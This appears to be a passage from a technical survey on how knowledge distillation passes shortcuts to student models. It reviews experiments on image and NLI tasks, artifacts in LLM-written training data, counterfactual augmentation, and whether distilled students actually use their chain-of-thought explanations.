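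Raza and colleagues' method beat ordinary distillation on 12 of 13 teacher–student pairs, by at most 1.6 points. Most of these results measure ordinary accuracy, which a shortcut can also improve. In a more relevant test, they changed the texture of the images. Accuracy fell from 80.3 to 49.1 per cent with their method and from 80.2 to 48.1 with ordinary distillation, so the added protection was small. The timing of the early copy mattered little. Taking it after 5 or 30 per cent of training gave accuracies of 80.3 and 80.6 per cent, close to the 80.5 at the default.

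The method depends on the teacher's shortcut features weakening during training. Suppose an early teacher has a background feature of 3 and a bird feature of 0, and the finished teacher has 3 and 2. Then Δh is 0 for the background and −2 for the bird. The bird feature changes most, and because the penalty ignores the sign of the change, it would discourage this useful feature and have no effect on the shortcut. Raza and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that shortcut features change more than useful ones. In their CIFAR-100 teacher, the measured presence of the suspected shortcut directions fell by about half during training, which supports the assumption there. The assumption is doubtful for a Waterbirds teacher trained in the standard way, which still relies heavily on the background when training ends.

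### When the teacher uses the shortcut

Closer matching can do harm if the teacher depends on the shortcut. If a teacher's heatmap gives a tie 40 per cent of the relevance, the explanation loss penalises any student whose heatmap does not, including one that ignores the tie. In Wu and colleagues' image experiments, when both the teacher's and the student's data contained the box cue, students trained by ordinary distillation classified by the box with nearly 100 per cent accuracy and neglected the photograph. Contrastive matching impeded learning of the clothing cue even when both datasets contained it, but the students still favoured the box.

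Boland and colleagues tested imperfect teachers by adding the shortcut to 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the positive chest X-rays used to train the teacher and to none of the negative ones. The shortcut's prevalence in the student's data was 85 per cent. When the shortcut was a moving square, the student performed nearly as well as a cleanly trained network even when 15 per cent of the teacher's positive images contained it. When it was noise or a fixed square, the student's performance fell noticeably at 5 per cent, which is only about 15 images. The shortcuts that are easiest to learn are therefore the most important to remove from a teacher's data, although those that are visible marks may also be the easiest for people to find.

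An engineer can check for a known shortcut before distilling by running the flip test on the teacher, but shortcuts that nobody thinks to test remain a risk. Bassi and colleagues' CLIP teacher scored 96.0 per cent whether the dogs wore the usual ties, switched ties or none, so it was suitable for that task. CLIP's accuracy can fall when backgrounds change, so this result does not make it a safe teacher for tasks with background shortcuts.

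### What a very small student can match

A small student may not be able to reproduce everything in its teacher's layers. If a student's layer has k features and a linear map connects them to the teacher's, the student can reproduce at most k independent directions. Minimising the average squared error favours the directions in which the teacher's features vary most. Suppose one direction represents scenery, with a variance of 6, another represents birds, with a variance of 3, and the student can keep only one. Ordinary feature matching would keep the scenery, while SubDistill could keep the birds because it selects directions by their relevance to the teacher's decision.

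The experiment with dogs and ties fits this account. A ResNet-18 trained to match CLIP's deep features classified about half the dogs correctly under every condition, which is chance for two breeds, while students that matched outputs or heatmaps reached 75 per cent or more. Bassi and colleagues suggest that CLIP's features contain much more than the task requires and are hard for a small network to learn from a small dataset. The training set may have contributed as much to the failure as the network, which started from random weights.

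Raza and colleagues also suspect a capacity limit. Their method failed to improve a ResNet-8×4, which has a sixth of its teacher's parameters. They suggest that such a small network may need simple cues that a larger one could replace. However, the ResNet's accuracy was only 0.2 points lower than with ordinary distillation, and the same teacher successfully taught two compact ShuffleNets, so the student's design may matter as much as its size.

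Lack of capacity does not explain the remaining failures in the pasted-digit experiment. With SubDistill and no digits, MobileNetV4 reached 96.8 per cent accuracy and EfficientFormerV2 reached 96.4, so both could learn to tell the birds apart. They fell to 66.9 and 58.3 per cent when every training image carried a digit, because the digits in the transfer set were still an easier way to get the right answers.

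## Small models trained on labels, text and explanations from a language model

The methods described so far need the teacher's probabilities or internal layers. A company that pays for access to a large language model often gets only text from it, so many engineers have the model write training data for a smaller one. They may ask it to label existing sentences, write new labelled ones, or explain the answers. These are all forms of distillation, since the student learns from a larger model's output, but they affect shortcuts differently.

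| What the language model writes | Shortcuts it can remove | Shortcuts it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for existing text | Those caused by human labelling errors | The labelling model's own shortcuts |
| New examples | Those that the new examples contradict | Phrases the model uses mainly for one label |
| Explanations | Rules that go straight from question to answer, if the student has to use the explanation | Links between words in the question and stock explanations |

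### Labels for existing text

Unlike soft labels, a single label omits the teacher's uncertainty. The effect of training on single labels on shortcuts depends partly on where the text came from. Relabelling SNLI with a language model would leave most of its artifacts in place. The word "nobody" would still appear mainly in contradictions, because crowdworkers wrote those sentences to be false. Text that wasn't written to fit a label avoids this problem, and a language model can label large amounts of it cheaply. Engineers can also choose sentences on which a known shortcut fails.

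However, the labelling model may itself use a shortcut. Suppose a language model relabelled MNLI and wrongly marked half of the 261 exceptions to the word-overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues found as entailments. The rule would then be right on 95 per cent of the pairs it applies to, up from 89, and a student would have half as many exceptions to learn from. These 130 or so errors would be only 0.03 per cent of the corpus, too few to notice in the overall error rate, so engineers need to check labels separately on examples that conflict with the shortcut. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, note that language models need validation as annotators, but their experiments are about generated text.

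### Cues in model-written hypotheses

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether language models leave artifacts as crowdworkers do. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) the same instructions SNLI's crowdworkers received. Each model wrote three hypotheses per premise for a third of SNLI's training premises. Proebsting and Poliak then trained BERT-base on the hypotheses alone and tested it on SNLI and the three generated datasets.

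| Accuracy without the premise (%) | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Trained on Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Trained on Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| Trained on GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

Guessing among the three labels would give about 33 per cent accuracy. All three model-written datasets have stronger cues than the human-written one, and GPT-4's are the strongest. The classifier trained on human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on human ones, so GPT-4's probably contain many of the same cues as the crowdworkers', but more consistently. GPT-4's hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premise and label, so it was not simply copying SNLI.

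The cues are also simple. A classifier that used only the counts of ten words scored over 60 per cent on each model-written dataset, but on SNLI it barely beat always choosing the most common label. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote.

Checking the labels for accuracy would not have revealed these cues. Proebsting and Poliak examined 300 pairs from each dataset and agreed with 94.3 per cent of GPT-4's labels, 92.7 per cent of SNLI's and 83.7 per cent of Mistral's, yet GPT-4's dataset had the strongest artifacts.

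Proebsting and Poliak (2025) did not test how much students that read both sentences would use these cues, and they say the harm to robustness is unclear. They also used a single prompt and models that are now old. Human-written data may not be a clean control, since they cite an estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of the crowdworkers hired for one summarisation task probably used a language model.

### Why writing to a label leaves cues

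A word becomes a cue when the generator uses it at different rates for different labels. If entailment (E), neutral (N) and contradiction (C) are equally common, the probability that a hypothesis containing the word w is a contradiction is

P(C | w) = P(w | C) / [P(w | E) + P(w | N) + P(w | C)]

Suppose a model uses "swimming" in 20 per cent of its contradictions and in 1 per cent of its hypotheses for each other label. A hypothesis containing the word then has a 20/22, or 91 per cent, chance of being a contradiction. Each hypothesis may be good on its own. For example, a hypothesis that two women are swimming in a pool contradicts a premise that they are hiking in the wilderness. The problem is visible only across the whole dataset, and a model that handles each premise separately has no access to its earlier outputs, so it can repeat a phrase thousands of times. SNLI's workers were advised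 not to reuse sentences, but a model cannot follow that advice across separate prompts.

Prompting for one label at a time can add further cues if the wording or worked examples differ between labels, because language models often copy words from their prompts. Proebsting and Poliak's prompt asked for all three hypotheses at once, but it gave a different example for each label. The example of a false caption was "The pets are sitting on a couch", and "sitting" and "couch" became cues for contradiction in Mistral's data. The example of a true caption began with "There", and 99 per cent of Mistral's hypotheses containing that word were entailments. Requesting the labels together is therefore not enough to prevent cues. Using the same hypothesis with different labels is a more direct solution.

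### Generated text with human labels

In *WANLI*, an earlier project, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had people assign the labels. They started with MultiNLI pairs on which RoBERTa-large's confidence had varied most during training, since such pairs often include exceptions to shortcuts. For each pair, they found four similar ones with the same label and gave all five to GPT-3 as a pattern to continue. From a group about percentages, GPT-3 wrote the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied". They kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions varied most. Crowdworkers then labelled these pairs and could revise them, though they revised only 3.5 per cent of the final pairs.

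GPT-3's intended labels would have been a poor substitute for human labels. Liu and colleagues selected equal numbers of pairs for each intended label, but after human labelling, contradictions made up only 15 per cent of the dataset. GPT-3 often failed to write a contradiction even when given five examples.

The table compares RoBERTa-large models trained on different data. Z-Aug is another generated dataset, filtered to reduce spurious correlations. Adversarial NLI consists of pairs that people wrote to fool existing classifiers.

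| Training data | Training pairs | HANS (%) | Adversarial NLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.1 | 32.4 |
| MultiNLI and Z-Aug | 754,000 | 80.5 | 33.4 |
| MultiNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0 | 36.8 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3 | 41.1 |

Training on WANLI instead of MultiNLI, the human-written control, raised accuracy on HANS by 11 points with about a quarter of the data. Adding MultiNLI to WANLI removed most of the gain, probably because word overlap predicts the correct label in many MultiNLI examples, which made that shortcut more useful again. The experiment does not separate the effect of GPT-3's text from the effects of the human labels and the choice of difficult examples. The trained model, RoBERTa-large, has about 355 million parameters, far more than most small task models.

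WANLI has weaker hypothesis cues than MultiNLI. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 41.6 per cent on WANLI and 49.6 per cent on a MultiNLI sample of the same size. WANLI also has some new cues, including "second" and "was". Liu and colleagues suggest these may come from using slightly different templates and different examples for each label.

### Counterfactual pairs for ELECTRA-small

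*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) keeps each hypothesis and uses GPT-5-mini to edit the premise so that the label changes. For example, "The boys are outside" becomes a contradiction when the edited premise puts the boys on a trampoline inside. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis gives the same answer for both premises, so it cannot get both right.

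The method first finds two-word phrases that predict a label. The score for phrase w and label l is

log(count(w, l)) · log(P(l | w) / P(l))

In SNLI, "nobody is" occurs in 1,784 contradiction pairs and in no pairs with another label, which gives it a score of about 8.3. Using the logarithm of the count keeps very common phrases such as "in the" from ranking at the top. GPT-5-mini then edits premises from pairs containing the high-scoring phrases, and a new pair is kept only if GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both approve it.

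Román Jaimes first trained ELECTRA-small on SNLI. He then continued training it on 14,631 new pairs and their originals, either alone or mixed with an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs that changed on each pass.

| Training | SNLI (%) | Counterfactual test (%) | Both versions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Then counterfactual pairs and their originals | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
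| Then the same, mixed with ordinary SNLI pairs | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

The first row looks like shortcut use. The model's accuracy was 81.6 per cent and it got both versions right 63.5 per cent of the time, so it got both wrong only about 0.3 per cent of the time. If errors on the two versions were independent, it would have got both wrong around 3 per cent of the time. Nearly every failed pair therefore had one right answer and one wrong one, as would happen if the model often gave the same answer to both versions.

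The improvement is harder to interpret because the test pairs came from the same generator and judges as the training pairs, so the student may have learned GPT-5-mini's style of editing. The method changes entailments to contradictions and contradictions to entailments, and it splits neutral pairs between the two. No edited premise is labelled neutral, so a student that recognised the edits could rule out that label. A classifier trained on premises alone would show whether this cue matters. Román Jaimes uses the student trained on human-written SNLI as a control, but does not include a student that received the same extra training on only human-written pairs.

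### A human-written test of generated counterfactuals

In *CoBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a more independent test, with counterfactuals written by people. Their method has a language model break a text into short subject–predicate–object statements. It changes the statements that determine the label, keeps those with suspected spurious words, and writes a new text from the result. They trained BERT-base on the original data with and without the generated texts.

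| Accuracy on human-written counterfactuals (%) | IMDB film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 52.3 | 70.2 |
| With counterfactuals from AutoCAD, an earlier method | 86.1 | 75.6 |
| With counterfactuals from CoBA | 87.2 | 75.8 |

Both methods helped greatly on film reviews and moderately on SNLI, with little difference between them. The comparison includes the student trained on human data, but not one trained on the same amount of generated text with the original labels, so some of the gain could come from more varied data. Jin and colleagues also report that CoBA raised BERT's ordinary MNLI accuracy from 82.4 to 91.1 per cent, well above the 85.9 per cent that Bhargava and colleagues got with BERT-large. Such a large gain from added text needs independent confirmation.

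CoBA may also protect common shortcuts. It trains several classifiers and finds the words that matter most to each. It treats words important to most of the classifiers as genuine evidence and those important to only a few as spurious. If every classifier had learned that "nobody" signals a contradiction, CoBA would treat "nobody" as genuine evidence.

In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model looks for shortcuts by reading training texts without their labels and proposing surface patterns, each with a true-or-false test that a program can run on every example. These patterns can include relations between parts of a text, so the method could in principle find word overlap. Human review may still be necessary, since *SALAD* (2025) notes that many methods for generating counterfactuals with language models rely on people or additional models to check the counterfactuals.

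The counterfactual results for ELECTRA-small and BERT-base do not include HANS, so they are not evidence that generated counterfactuals reduce reliance on word overlap.

### Students that ignore their explanations

A student trained on a language model's explanations, also called rationales, usually learns to write an explanation and then an answer. The answer can depend on the explanation, but if the question alone predicts the answer, the student may learn to answer without using the explanation.

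*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the training explanations often contain little that would help a student answer the question. Of 100 explanations written by GPT-3, 42 added no information to the question and 37 did not justify the answer. *SCOTT* also tested whether students used their own explanations, by replacing half the words or word fragments in them at random before the student answered. A student trained on human-written explanations lost as little as 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, so it must have got most of its answers from the question.

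Larger students answered more accurately, but their explanations were less useful for predicting their answers, so small size was an advantage in avoiding this shortcut. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at answering without the explanation.

Their remedy has two parts. The first improves the explanations by changing how the teacher, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, chooses each word or fragment t. The choice gets a bonus of

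log [ P(t | correct answer) / P(t | wrong answer) ]

A word with probability 0.3 given the correct answer and 0.1 given the wrong one gets a bonus of 1.1, while a word equally likely given either answer gets none. Human raters judged that 63 per cent of the resulting explanations supported the answer, compared with 48 per cent of ordinary explanations.

The second part is counterfactual training. The teacher also explains a wrong answer, and the student learns to give that answer when it receives that explanation. For example, when asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the student learns to answer "no" with one explanation and "yes" with another, so the question alone no longer determines the answer. With this training, students' answers depended more on their explanations, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

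However, a student can follow its explanation and still use a shortcut. It might choose a stock explanation because of a word in the question, then give the answer that the explanation supports. Randomising the explanation would change the answer, so the student would appear to be reasoning properly. The experiment also lacks a student trained on answers alone, so it cannot show whether explanations reduce shortcut use compared with direct training. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023) includes this control on CommonsenseQA, but it compares accuracy, not shortcut use.

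### Shuffled and incorrect explanations

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) tests whether explanations have to make sense to help a student model. It shuffles the words in each training explanation and places the explanation either before or after the answer. The figures below are averages over three datasets.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
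| Explanation before answer | 67.7 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| Shuffled explanation before answer | 36.4 | 34.5 | 27.2 |
| Explanation after answer | 70.7 | 75.5 | 73.2 |
| Shuffled explanation after answer | 70.1 | 74.2 | 71.6 |

Students did best when they gave the answer before the explanation, even though they could not then use the explanation to find the answer. Shuffling the words in these explanations lowered average accuracy by less than 2 points, so most of the benefit must come from the words themselves and not their order. The words may teach the student useful facts or strengthen surface associations, and accuracy alone does not show which.

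The collapse when shuffled text comes before the answer shows that earlier text can affect the answer. It doesn't show that students reason from coherent explanations, because having to write nonsense first may simply disrupt them. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) uses a cleaner design. One student learns from correct intermediate steps, and another from steps that give the wrong problem type and irrelevant facts. Both are trained on correct final answers, so equal accuracy would mean that students didn't need correct steps to get the answers right.

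### Correcting explanations and weighting examples

Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, train students to answer from correct explanations and to rewrite incorrect ones. They also weight each example by

exp(−(L_r + L_a + |L_r − L_a|) / τ)

where L_r is the student's loss on the explanation, L_a is its loss on the answer, and τ controls how much the weights vary. The sum in brackets equals twice the larger loss, so an example gets a high weight only if the student finds both parts easy. This reduces the influence of muddled explanations, but it could also favour examples that a shortcut solves. Sanh and colleagues and Lee and Lee did the opposite, giving more weight to examples that a weak or plainly trained model gets wrong.

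With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 student, the full method averaged 52.9 per cent over five benchmarks, compared with 44.3 per cent for ordinary training on explanations. The main comparison doesn't include a student trained on answers alone, so it is again unclear how much the explanations themselves help. SCOTT averaged only 31.6 per cent, although Wang and colleagues had found little loss of accuracy on their own tasks. One possible reason for the low score is that a student that follows its own explanations does badly when they are poor.

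Xie and colleagues had language models judge whether each student's explanation supported its answer. This tests whether the two are consistent, so a student that chose its answer from a surface cue and then wrote a convincing justification would pass.

### Changing answers and changing evidence

Some distilled students depend on the reasoning they write. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) compares models' answers before and after reasoning. Distilled reasoning models changed their initial answer in 65 per cent of cases, often correcting a mistake, compared with 25 per cent for models trained to follow instructions and 24 per cent for reasoning models that were not distilled. The distilled models were also less certain before reasoning. This suggests that students do not always choose an answer first and then write reasoning to fit it, although reasoning that changes an answer may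 itself rely on a surface cue.

Distillation can also improve a student's answers while making its reasoning worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports this result after comparing the same student before and after distillation on medical explanations and checking the individual steps for factual errors. Worse reasoning matters in medicine even if the student's answer doesn't depend on the steps, because a doctor may read them as the reason for the answer.

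*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) applies a version of the flip test to students that answer from documents. It pairs scientific documents that give different correct answers to the same question, and it also deletes the relevant evidence. A student that keeps giving the same answer is not relying on the document, even if its explanation appears to cite the document well.
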